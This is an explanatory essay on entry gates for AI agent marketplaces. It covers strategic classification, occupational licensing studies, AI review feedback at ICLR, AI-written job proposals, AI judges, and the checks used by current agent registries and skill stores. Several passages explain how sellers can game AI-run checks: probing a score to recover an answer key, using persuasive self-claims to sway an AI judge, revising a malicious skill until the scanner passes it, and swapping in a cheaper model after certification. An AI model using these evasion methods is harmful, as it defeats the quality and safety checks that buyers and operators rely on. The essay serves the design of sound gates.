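A marketplace might keep its criteria secret, as well as its questions, to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders. In an agent marketplace, a company with hundreds of listed agents would see hundreds of decisions, so it could work out the criteria more easily than a hobbyist, who might see only one.

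*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) tests how quickly a secret rule can lose its value. In its experiments, within 100 observed decisions, the accuracy of a fixed rule fell to what it would have been if everyone had known the rule. Choosing at random among several rules worked better, because people could know every rule and still not know which one they would face.

Secrecy can also make a gate less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error the "price of opacity." In the book example, the school that sets its bar at 150 relies on suitable families to buy enough books to reach it. If the bar is secret, a suitable family with 110 books may guess that it needs 120, buy ten more and be rejected. Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which secrecy always increases error, and recommend transparency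 in those cases.

Other theoretical work also finds that disclosure can help the decision-maker. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who don't know the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. When the rule is hidden, the decision-maker can't guarantee as low a limit on its number of mistakes. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from revealing its algorithm. Revealing it can sometimes even make its predictions more accurate, though users are not always better off.

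All this supports publishing the criteria, but not the test questions. A seller that knows it will be judged on indemnification clauses can make its agent better at reading them, but if it also knows which contract is on the test, it can store the right answer instead, which doesn't help buyers.

Questions leak too, so the operator needs to replace them. Replacing them costs money because someone has to find new contracts and check the answers. It can also make the test noisier if some sets of questions are harder than others, and that noise weakens the incentive to improve. The operator could reduce this problem by trying new questions on a few agents of known quality before using them for scoring.

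Limits on retries also protect the answer key. Suppose sellers must identify which of two parties is responsible in each of 50 contracts, and they see only their total score. A seller can change one answer at a time, see whether the total rises or falls, and learn the whole key in about 50 attempts. With three attempts a year, that would take more than 16 years. But a strict limit also slows down honest sellers checking whether a repair worked, and it fails if sellers can get more attempts by opening new accounts. The operator could offer unlimited practice on old questions and save the limited attempts for new ones.

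### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

A large experiment at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference, shows what feedback can do when no decision depends on it. ICLR asks researchers to review the papers that others submit. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads a review and suggests improvements. It looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. If a reviewer called an assumption "strong", for example, the system might ask them to explain why that was a problem.

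Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, which arrived roughly an hour after submission. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Some selected reviews received no feedback, mostly because they were already good. If reviewers had revised none of these, the revision rate for the whole selected group would still have been 22%.

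Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the suggestions. The result therefore shows that reviewers who took most of the advice usually improved their reviews, but not how much the feedback improved the average review.

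The evidence for the whole group is weaker. On average, reviews selected for feedback grew by 14 more words than those in the control group, and authors' replies were 6% longer, but longer reviews aren't necessarily better. The acceptance rate was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Still, the feedback led to improvement without a gate. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see it, and it played no part in decisions about papers, so reviewers had little reason to game the system. The feedback identified what to fix, so it probably worked by making improvement easier.

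Most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing, however. A marketplace might get more sellers to respond by requiring them to act on its advice before it lists them, but that would also give them a reason to satisfy the feedback system instead of the customer. We can't tell from the ICLR experiment which effect would matter more. The feedback cost only about 50 cents per review, so a marketplace could afford to test both optional and required advice.

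### Job applications written by AI

A criterion can stop being useful to employers when AI makes it easy to meet. On Freelancer.com, a site where people hire workers for short tasks, applicants send a price and a brief written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job.

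Before the release of ChatGPT, employers valued tailored proposals. All else equal, scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs that typically paid about $100. Applicants who spent longer on a proposal usually produced a more tailored one, and those hired with more tailored proposals were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. The average proposal took less than a minute and a half, but even that small effort gave employers some information about the applicant.

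In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that could write a tailored proposal with one click. Proposals written with it later averaged 11.9 on the 18-point scale, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By 2024, the value of one standard deviation of tailoring had fallen to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. The time an applicant spent still predicted this, but employers couldn't see it.

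To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market as if written proposals gave employers no useful information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These changes were not observed on the site, and the model removes a signal that employers were still using to some extent in 2024.

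Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch. They studied web programming and internet marketing jobs, and used a simpler measure of tailoring based on the words a proposal shared with the job post. Workers who had previously written the least tailored proposals gained the most from the tool. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. Employers turned to workers' records on the site instead, and the correlation between reputation and hearing back rose by 22%.

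Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99% of its earlier level. A larger fall might be expected if employers had started to choose much worse workers. But language models may also have helped those workers write code, which could have hidden the effect of worse choices. Employers may also have relied partly on reputation, though Cui and colleagues warn that this could favor established workers over newcomers.

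Tailored proposals helped employers sort applicants because good applicants were more willing to make the effort, though tailoring was unlikely to make anyone a much better programmer. Once a tool could tailor a proposal in one click, a weak applicant could look as careful as a strong one, so a and b were almost equal. AI sellers' product descriptions are weak evidence for the same reason.

### AI judges

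Some marketplaces will use AI agents to question other agents before admitting them. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested a version of this with job applications. They created three résumés for each of 200 job postings: a strong match, a borderline one and a weak one.

In the simpler procedure, a single model read the résumé and the posting, scored the match from both the employer's and the candidate's point of view, and passed the application if the average was high enough. In the alternative, one agent saw only the résumé and spoke for the candidate, while another saw only the posting and asked questions. They updated their scores as they talked, and a high score from one could not make up for a low score from the other.

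The two-agent procedure passed far more borderline applications, though the agents had no new information about the applicants. Over three runs, the pass rate rose from 4.5% to 26.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 6.5% to 16.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. The procedure also rejected some applications that the single model had passed, so it wasn't simply more lenient. In one run with Opus 4.7, it turned down ten strong matches that the single model had accepted, and accepted five that the single model had turned down.

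Gao and Jiang measured which applicants advanced, but the applicants were invented, so the study could not test whether those who advanced would have done the job better. It also does not show that conversation caused the difference in pass rates, because the procedures had different pass rules and used different amounts of computation. It does show that a pass rate can rise almost sixfold when no applicant has improved. An operator that changes its screening procedure therefore needs to run the old and new versions on the same agents before it treats a higher pass rate as evidence that the agents have improved.

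Some of the decisions also depended on chance. Gao and Jiang adjusted the single model's passing threshold so that it passed about as many applications overall as the two-agent procedure, then reran 36 applications that both had consistently passed. The two-agent procedure passed 34 of them in all three new runs. Of 20 applications that only the two-agent procedure had consistently passed, it passed 11 in all three new runs. Overall, though, the two procedures were about equally repeatable.

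A more direct threat is that text can sway AI judges. Researchers have found that language models grading a piece of work can respond to its presentation and to claims it contains about itself, as well as to whether it is right. In Galdin and Silbert's study, the writing tool more than doubled the average score, but higher scores were no longer associated with better work. The grading model measured tailoring, as Galdin and Silbert intended, and in a small check it disagreed with human readers no more than the readers disagreed with each other. But a marketplace that admitted programmers on those scores would have rewarded them for using the tool.

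In the effort condition, persuasive text raises b, the unimproved agent's chance of passing. In the earlier example of a well-placed bar, a seller would spend up to $7 on improving its agent. If persuasive text raises b from 20% to 70%, that limit falls to $2. If it also raises the improved agent's chance from 90% to 95%, the limit is still only $2.50. Because the text costs almost nothing to produce, sellers that would have improved their agents may work on persuading the judge instead.

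The safest defense against persuasion is to give the judge less to decide. If the operator has already checked which party must pay under a test contract, the judge only has to decide whether the agent named that party and doesn't need to read the agent's account of how careful it was. Work with no single right answer is harder to protect, but the operator can withhold the seller's claims from the judge and ask human experts to recheck a random sample of decisions against the original contracts.

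## Entry requirements that shrink the market

An AI gatekeeper can assess only the sellers that apply, even if nobody can fool it. Every gatekeeping process requires something of applicants, such as a fee, paperwork or a test run, and some good sellers will decide that a listing isn't worth the trouble.

### Who applies

A seller applies when

chance of passing × expected profit > cost of applying

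Suppose an honest seller would earn $10 from a listing and has a 0.6 chance of passing. An application is then worth $6 on average. The seller applies if applying costs $4 but not if it costs $7, even though its work is equally good in both cases.

The operator can see which sellers it rejected, but not which ones never applied. A marketplace that turns down only 5% of applicants may still have put off half of the good sellers. Counting abandoned applications would give the operator a rough idea of how many sellers it is losing.

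Fixed costs deter small sellers most. Suppose applying costs $600 whatever the seller's size, each job brings in $1 of profit, and the chance of passing is again 0.6. Applying is worthwhile only for a seller that expects more than 1,000 jobs if it passes. A company expecting 5,000 will apply, but a hobbyist expecting 300 will stay out, even with a better agent.

False rejections make this worse for newcomers, because a short record is less reliable evidence of quality. If a good newcomer has only a 0.4 chance of passing, it needs to expect 1,500 jobs for applying to be worthwhile. A company with ten agents can also be fairly confident that some will pass, whereas a newcomer with one agent may lose everything it spent on applying.

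A costly application can even attract the wrong sellers. Suppose a dishonest seller has only a 0.3 chance of passing but would earn $25 from a listing by charging full price for careless work. Applying is worth $7.50 on average to this seller, so if an application costs $7, it applies and the honest seller doesn't.

If the cost is a fee, the operator can sometimes fix this by refunding it to sellers that pass. With a refundable fee of $12, the honest seller expects $6 in profit and $4.80 in lost fees, so it applies. The dishonest seller expects $7.50 in profit and $8.40 in lost fees, so it stays away. The refund works because honest sellers pass more often, so it doesn't help when the test fails honest and dishonest sellers equally often, and it doesn't make up for time spent on paperwork.

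### Counting the lost trades

The earlier example with three sellers, in which B improved and C left, covered only the sellers' market shares. Suppose the market also shrank from 100 jobs before the gate to 80 afterwards, because some of C's customers gave up looking.

| Seller | Jobs | Done well | Done badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 → 48 | 45 → 43.2 | 5 → 4.8 |
| B | 30 → 32 | 21 → 25.6 | 9 → 6.4 |
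| C | 20 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Market | 100 → 80 | 74 → 68.8 | 26 → 11.2 |

With the gate, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86, but sellers do 5.2 fewer good jobs as well as 14.8 fewer bad ones. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the gate is worth having only if the loss from a bad job is more than about 0.35 (5.2 / 14.8) of the gain from a good one.

Suppose a correct contract summary is worth $20 to the buyer and seller together. If a wrong one costs them $5, the gate leaves the market $30 worse off. If a wrong one costs them $10, the gate leaves the market $44 better off, before subtracting the cost of running it. Average quality rises by the same amount in both cases.

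B's improvement makes the gate much easier to justify. If B had stayed at 0.7 and nothing else had changed, the market would have lost 8.4 good jobs and avoided only 11.6 bad ones. The gate would then be worthwhile only if the harm from a bad job were more than 0.72 times the benefit of a good one. A gate that only sorts sellers can still be worthwhile, but for the same loss of trade it needs to prevent more serious mistakes.

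### Minimum standards in theory

Governments have long imposed entry requirements through occupational licensing, which bars people from a job unless they meet conditions set by law. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland showed that quality deteriorates in a wide range of markets when buyers can't see it, as Akerlof had suggested. He found that minimum standards like these improve some of those markets, but not all.

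According to the Healthcare Economist blog's summary of the model, a standard is more likely to help where good quality is cheap to provide, but certification would probably be better even where licensing helps. One reason is that sellers without a certificate can keep trading. For instance, after eBay made its badge stricter in 2009, entry rose slightly in the categories the change affected most.

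Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In the used-car market with an inspector, for example, owners whose cars pass a stricter standard can charge more, so they prefer it even though it reduces the total gains from trade. An agent marketplace that lets its biggest sellers write the entrance test has the same problem.

In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger found that some of these conclusions depend on what suppliers could earn elsewhere. In Akerlof's market, owners of the best cars leave first because they give up the most by selling cheaply. If better suppliers give up less than worse ones, quality is not generally too low, and licensing is not always desirable. This might apply to some AI agents, because a strong model that finishes a job in one attempt can cost less to run than a weak one that needs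 ten.

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a license as compulsory training and shows how it can reduce skimping that buyers don't see. Suppose careless work loses a seller $5 of future business. If careful work costs an untrained seller $8 extra and a trained one $3 extra, only the trained seller will take care. Sellers may not pay for training on their own if buyers can't tell who has it, so requiring it can raise the quality of their work.

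But Shapiro also found that licensing tends to help customers who value quality highly and hurt those who don't. A law firm might welcome a rule that every contract summarizer must run on an expensive model, but a tenant who only wants the gist of a lease would have to pay for reliability they don't need.

### Licensed home repairs

American states set very different entry requirements for plumbers, electricians and painters. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences to study a website where customers describe a job and professionals send quotes. The data cover more than a million requests over eight months.

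The researchers scored how demanding each state's rules were for each occupation. Oregon's rules for pest control, which are about average, require applicants to be at least 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, which are one standard deviation stricter, require applicants to be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams, attend five hours of classes and have five years of experience. An exam can test whether someone knows how to fit a pipe, and experience may teach it, but a fee or a minimum age mostly limits who can apply.

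Farronato and colleagues then compared jobs across states, allowing for differences between local areas and between types of service. Where the rules were one standard deviation stricter, customers got 2.2% fewer quotes. Quoted prices were 3.9% higher, and prices paid were 3.2% higher. The increase was mostly on expensive jobs. It exceeded 20% for jobs the researchers predicted would cost more than $1,000, though that estimate is imprecise.

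Customers under stricter rules were no more likely to give five stars or to use the site again. About 48% of hires led to a five-star review, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about one percentage point. The study therefore found neither an improvement effect nor a sorting effect on reviews or repeat use.

However, a homeowner who notices that an electrician was late may not discover bad wiring for years. Farronato and colleagues accept that their measures could miss such dangers and rare but very damaging mistakes. They also left out occupations in states that don't regulate them, so their results compare strict licensing with lax licensing rather than with none.

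In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Blair and Fisher compared neighboring counties across state borders where only one state required a license for a task. Licensing reduced the chance that a professional accepted a customer's request by 13.9 percentage points, or 25%. Customers searched about as much on both sides of the border, but fewer professionals were available where a license was required.

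The website in the Farronato study also let professionals display a badge once it had checked their license, which usually took a few days. This delay allowed a comparison of the same professional just before and after the badge appeared. Customers were no more likely to hire a professional after the badge appeared, although they responded when a professional received a first review. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of customers named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

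In the published version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licenses and reviews as substitutes. If so, a badge may be most useful to newcomers without reviews.

### The cost to workers and customers

Customers might accept fewer sellers and higher prices if the work improved enough. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) weighs these effects against each other. It uses a national survey of workers to study occupations that some states license and others don't. For example, opticians need a license in Texas but not in Louisiana.

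Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing everyone in an occupation, rather than nobody, raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment in the occupation by 29%. They adjust for general differences between states and between occupations, and assume that states with more licensing in an occupation are otherwise comparable to states with less.

The study used people's choices to work out who gained or lost. Workers avoided the occupation, which implies that higher wages did not fully make up for the time and money a license takes. The wage increase covered only about 60% of that time and money. Customers were willing to pay more, but the increase was only 80% of the rise in price.

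Customers therefore seem to have considered the licensed work better. This could be an improvement effect, because workers had more training, or a sorting effect, because different people entered the occupation. Either way, the gain was too small to cover the cost. Kleiner and Soltas estimate the overall loss at 12% of the value that the occupation's work creates for workers and customers, with workers bearing about 70% of the loss and customers 30%.

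These figures apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas also extrapolate from how the effect varies with the share of states that license an occupation. They estimate that in occupations every state licenses, such as medicine, a license raises what customers will pay by 50%, which is enough to justify it. In occupations no state licenses, they estimate no effect on what customers will pay. An operator might similarly set entry requirements for agents that review contracts but not for agents that schedule meetings.

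The method assumes that customers value training correctly and that bad work harms nobody else, and neither assumption is safe for AI agents. The customer in the contract review didn't notice the mistake and so would have had no reason to pay more for an agent that avoided it. A study like this one could show no benefit from an entry requirement that had prevented a serious loss.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

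Early American laws on midwives provide much better evidence that an entry requirement can raise quality, because the outcome does not depend on what customers notice. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen cities began requiring midwives to be licensed. At the start of that period, most women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, and usually nobody else was there to correct poor care.

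Anderson and colleagues compared deaths from pregnancy and childbirth in each state before and after its midwife licensing law with those in states whose rules did not change at the same time. Licensing reduced these deaths by 7–8% (the margin of error runs from about 3% to 12%), from a typical level of about 650 per 100,000 births. Midwives attended roughly 40% of births before the First World War, so deaths among their own patients may have fallen by about 18%.

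States might have passed these laws while improving public health in other ways, so the researchers checked for this. Maternal deaths had not started to fall faster just before the laws. Deaths from tetanus, and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall when the laws came in, although a general improvement in hygiene should have reduced both. City records, which include places that acted before their states did, gave a similar estimate of 6.7% once the researchers accounted for each city's existing trend.

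In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the laws, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or a county health officer. Lessons in South Carolina mainly covered cleanliness and what not to do. Midwives elsewhere learned to recognize danger signs and call a doctor. Deaths fell by about 5% even in these eight states. They may have fallen further where midwives had to graduate from a recognized school, but the difference could be due to chance.

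This effect seems to come at least partly from midwives improving. The instruction cost little, most applicants could expect to pass, and it covered mistakes that killed people. Infections that midwives could have prevented by washing their hands were a leading cause of maternal death. An agent marketplace could similarly give every new seller a short set of practice contracts that cover the most damaging mistakes, then test for those mistakes.

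Sorting probably also contributed, but nobody can say how much. Census records show no significant change in the number of professional midwives, but they largely missed the untrained women who helped a relative or neighbor give birth once or twice a year. If the laws stopped the most dangerous of these women from attending births, maternal deaths would have fallen even if no midwife had learned anything.

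Licensing can also enlarge a market if it gives people a legal way to enter. Kiser (2024) studied American births between 1989 and 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or babies. A marketplace operator that refuses all unknown developers could likewise increase participation by offering them a test.

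### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires app developers, among others, to protect users' personal data and often to get consent before using it. Because the law regulates how an app handles data, not whether the app is useful, it works in that respect like an extra cost of entry.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

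In the paper's model, developers launch an app if they expect it to earn more than it costs to create. The law raised costs and made it harder to earn money from targeted advertising. Owners of existing apps already know what their apps earn, so the law should remove only those with low earnings. Developers of new apps have to guess, and when their guesses are poor, higher costs also stop some apps that would have done well.

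The data on new apps fit this account. The number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell by nearly the same proportion as total launches. Suppose one in 50 new apps becomes popular and nobody can predict which. Cutting launches from 1,000 to 500 would cut the number of popular apps from 20 to 10. The average app would be no better than before, because the cut would neither improve individual apps nor remove mainly the worse ones.

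Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. The estimate leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Apps collected data less intrusively after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had caused much of the fall. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would soon have to meet newer technical requirements, and in 2018 it began the first large removal of outdated apps in the store's ten-year history. The number of apps started to drop in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable collapse under the same law. It lost 8% of its apps before the law took effect and about a tenth in the quarters after.

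This criticism casts doubt on the exit figure. Janßen and colleagues concluded that changes in Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the exits, but they seem to have overlooked this removal. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to the removal, since deleting old apps doesn't stop anyone from launching a new one. But the Oxford researchers suggest that Google's tighter reviews and a new search algorithm could have discouraged newcomers.

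A survey by Janßen and colleagues also provides some direct evidence that the law mattered. Of the 650 German developers surveyed, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true figures may be higher.

Many of the missing apps were outdated or copied, and the gatekeeper usefully removed them, if the Oxford researchers are right, but if Janßen and colleagues are right, developers withdrew or abandoned many apps that people would have used. The number of apps in the store is the same either way. An agent marketplace can avoid this uncertainty by recording whether it or the seller removed each listing, and why.

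### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has adopted a rule that rations access without testing quality at all. Each author may submit at most two new papers in a calendar month, and may have no more than three active submissions.

A cap like this affects only people who would otherwise submit three or more papers in a month, so the total can keep rising as more people submit one or two. Coauthors may also be able to take turns submitting, in which case a group of four could post eight papers a month.

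The cap could still affect quality indirectly. A researcher with five thin papers might combine them into two better ones or post only the best two. But the cap delays a third paper regardless of its quality, and it doesn't stop anyone from posting two poor papers every month.

Other arXiv rules do concern content. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" before it suspends anyone, which should keep false accusations rare. The risk of suspension gives authors a good reason to check their references, though a paper with accurate references can still be wrong.

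arXiv applies a broader test to review articles and position papers in computer science, for which it relies on peer review elsewhere, as The Decoder describes. Peer review can judge the argument as well as the references. It also makes authors wait for someone else's decision, and newcomers may find that harder to obtain.

An agent marketplace may need a cap too, because developers can use AI to produce new agents faster than the operator can test them. A fixed cap would reduce the queue but give developers little reason to improve what they submit. The operator could instead start every developer with a small allowance and raise it when random checks show that their listed agents do good work. Developers would then have to make their existing agents reliable before they could list more.

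## Gates on agent marketplaces today and what AI sellers can change

The gates on agent marketplaces in 2026 mostly check who a seller is and whether its software is dangerous. An agent that writes fluent but wrong contract summaries could pass nearly all of them. The table covers the listings of two agent protocols, the blockchain standard ERC-8004, the agent add-on store ClawHub, and two live marketplaces.

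| Where | What the gate checks | How often | What passing brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol registry | Who owns the name; obvious abuse | At publication, and when maintainers act on a problem | A listing that marketplaces can copy |
| Agent2Agent agent card | Nothing about quality | Never | Other agents can find and call it |
| ERC-8004 | That owners don't rate their own agents | At each rating | A public identity and score |
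| ClawHub | Malware and risky behavior | At publication, then daily | A listing without a warning |
| Circle | Sanctions lists; whether the service responds | Continuously | A place in a catalog that agents search |
| OKX AI | Whether results arrive | Every job | Payment and a public record |

### Open registries

The MCP Registry lists servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. A publisher must prove it controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy its listings.

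According to the MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy, insecure or low-quality, and advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation." A removed server gets the status "deleted", and its publisher can appeal on GitHub by explaining why the server doesn't meet the criteria for removal. A working contract summarizer stays listed even if its summaries are inaccurate. In the effort condition, a and b are both close to 1, so the listing gives the summarizer's owner no reason to improve it.

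An agent that uses the Agent2Agent protocol describes its skills in a file called an agent card. The seller writes the card, so it advertises the agent but doesn't screen it. Open systems like this turn away very few sellers, though marketplaces can add their own stricter checks.

### Ratings on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording information about agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It has separate registries for agents' identities, customers' ratings and independent checks of agents' work. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the standard includes ratings and checks because it cannot guarantee that the abilities an agent advertises work or are harmless.

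For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating recorded on three blockchains between the launch in January 2026 and May 13. About 173,000 agents had registered, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file listing at least one service. The registry for independent checks, which comes closest to measuring competence, had not launched on any of the three chains.

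Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent, even without having hired it. An owner can get around this ban by opening another account. About 99% of the ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

The standard's built-in score is a plain average, which is easy to move. Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m, and no rating can exceed 100. To reach a score of t, it needs

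n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings. With four ratings averaging 80, it needs four more to reach 90. The median agent needed only one. On Base, a rating cost about a quarter of a cent to submit, while the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace.

Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers had received their first funds from the same source as other reviewers, which suggests that someone was running them in groups. Without these reviewers' ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings. Shared funding doesn't prove cheating, since strangers can receive their first funds from the same exchange. But if a seller can buy the same score for a few cents, even honest ratings give it little reason to improve. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether buyers relied on the scores,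 so the effect on quality is unknown.

### Scanning add-ons for malware

A skill is a set of written instructions that tells an AI agent how to do a task with its tools. ClawHub is the public store of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub began screening skills after attackers used the store to spread malware.

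OpenClaw sends every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which uses a language model to work out what the skill does. OpenClaw's store automatically approves skills that look benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all skills every day. Publishers can read the full scan report and email the store to contest a mistake. The report helps honest publishers fix problems, but it also lets an attacker revise a skill until the scan comes back clean.

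A publisher has more reason to fix a skill if the scan is accurate. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners whose results appear on ClawHub. At least two of the scanners gave different results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Two people with software security experience then judged 180 skills, drawn from a pool of 276, without seeing the scanners' results. They marked a skill as faulty if it raised a definite concern that a person ought to review, which is a much broader test than whether it contained malware.

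Their results give a and b for each scanner. The last column is the most that a publisher would spend on fixing a faulty skill if a clean result were worth $10:

| Scanner | Sound skill passes (a) | Faulty skill passes (b) | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 81% | 39% | $4.20 |
| Static analysis of the code | 95% | 78% | $1.70 |
| VirusTotal | 85% | 75% | $1.00 |

These rates apply only to the 276 skills in the pool, whose files had not changed since March, and may not hold for the whole store. Even so, a scanner that passes 85% of sound skills and 75% of faulty ones gives publishers very little reason to repair anything. It can also penalize publishers of harmless projects. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of skill stores, found that scanning a skill without the surrounding project can make harmless projects look malicious. It concludes that checking the whole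 project takes more resources but is practical for periodic scans.

The store kept growing while scanning was in force, from 33,399 skills on March 20, 2026 to 65,175 on June 22. Scanning may still have reduced participation, because OpenClaw had just become extremely popular and the store might have grown faster without scanning. Of the skills listed in June, 97.5% were still there three weeks later.

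No published study seems to have measured whether the same skills got better after scanning began. Outsiders may now find this difficult to measure because, during Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline and the store stopped showing the text of comments.

Comparing stores at one point in time is easier. It can show which store has safer skills, but not whether its gate made publishers improve or only attracted more careful ones. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, using scans done within a month of 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp, two stores that control publication differently.

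A publisher that fails one store's checks can also go to another store. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) notes that each scanning service covers only its own catalog, and proposes a common marketplace, run by a neutral party, that would check every published version. That would make it harder to hide a bad skill by moving it. However, two skills that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so users would also need to scan the combination they install.

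### Payments and delivery

Circle checks sellers before and after it lists them. Staff review each application by hand, according to Circle's *Get listed*, although the company plans to automate submissions. Circle drops sellers from the catalog if they later fail its sanctions checks, according to its *Agent Marketplace*. The sanctions checks give a lawful seller nothing to improve. Circle also checks that a service responds, which gives its owner a reason to keep it running.

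OKX opened its marketplace in June 2026 after a trial with 50 service providers (The Paypers, *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*). Agents there build public track records they can take elsewhere. Buyers pay only on delivery, The Block reported, so a seller that takes a job and disappears earns nothing. But a wrong summary that arrives on time still counts as a delivery unless the buyer notices the mistake.

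Neither company seems to have published evidence on whether its checks changed the quality of agents' work or the number of sellers.

### What a developer can change

An agent's developer usually decides whether to improve it, and has faster options than someone retraining a human worker. A state with strict licensing rules may require a plumber to have five years of experience, while a developer may be able to switch an agent to a stronger model in an afternoon, then spend longer testing that nothing else has broken.

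Sellers can also use more computation on each job. Suppose an agent has to identify which of two parties must pay, and it is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, taking the majority of three answers raises its accuracy to 78%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 84%. The extra answers add to the cost of the job, though, and they help much less if the model misreads the same clause every time.

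Repairing tools is slower. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines how developers fixed security flaws in programs that agents use as tools. The average repair changed about 204 lines of code across three or four files, and about one in ten repaired programs remained open to attack. An AI coding agent may be able to write such a repair quickly, but someone still has to check it.

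The easiest response for a seller may be to advertise fewer tasks. Suppose an agent gets 95% of short contracts right and 60% of long ones, and handles equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 77.5%. If the seller withdraws it from long contracts, its accuracy rises to 95%, although the agent works as before. The decomposition formula would count this sorting between tasks as improvement because the seller's own average rose, which is another reason to log the type of job. Withdrawing helps customers mainly if a better agent takes the long contracts.

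Nobody seems to have directly compared the costs of these changes with the cost of retraining people. A worker pays for training once and keeps the skill, but an agent's owner pays for a stronger model or extra computation on every job. The owner can therefore save money by undoing the improvement.

### A cheaper model after the test

Suppose a stronger model costs $0.30 more per contract. Using it adds $15 to the cost of a 50-contract entrance test and $300 a month to the cost of handling 1,000 customer contracts. A seller that uses the stronger model for the test and then switches back keeps its certificate and avoids the $300 monthly cost. A human seller, such as a plumber, can put less effort into a job but can't save money by becoming less skilled.

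A listing may not show that a developer has switched to a cheaper model. The MCP Registry doesn't let publishers alter the details of a published version, so an update needs a new version number. But a listing can give the address of a server that the publisher runs, and the publisher can then replace the model on that server without changing the listing. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's Alexa assistant, an older market, which found that developers could change what an add-on did after it was approved. How often developers of certified agents switch to cheaper models is unknown.

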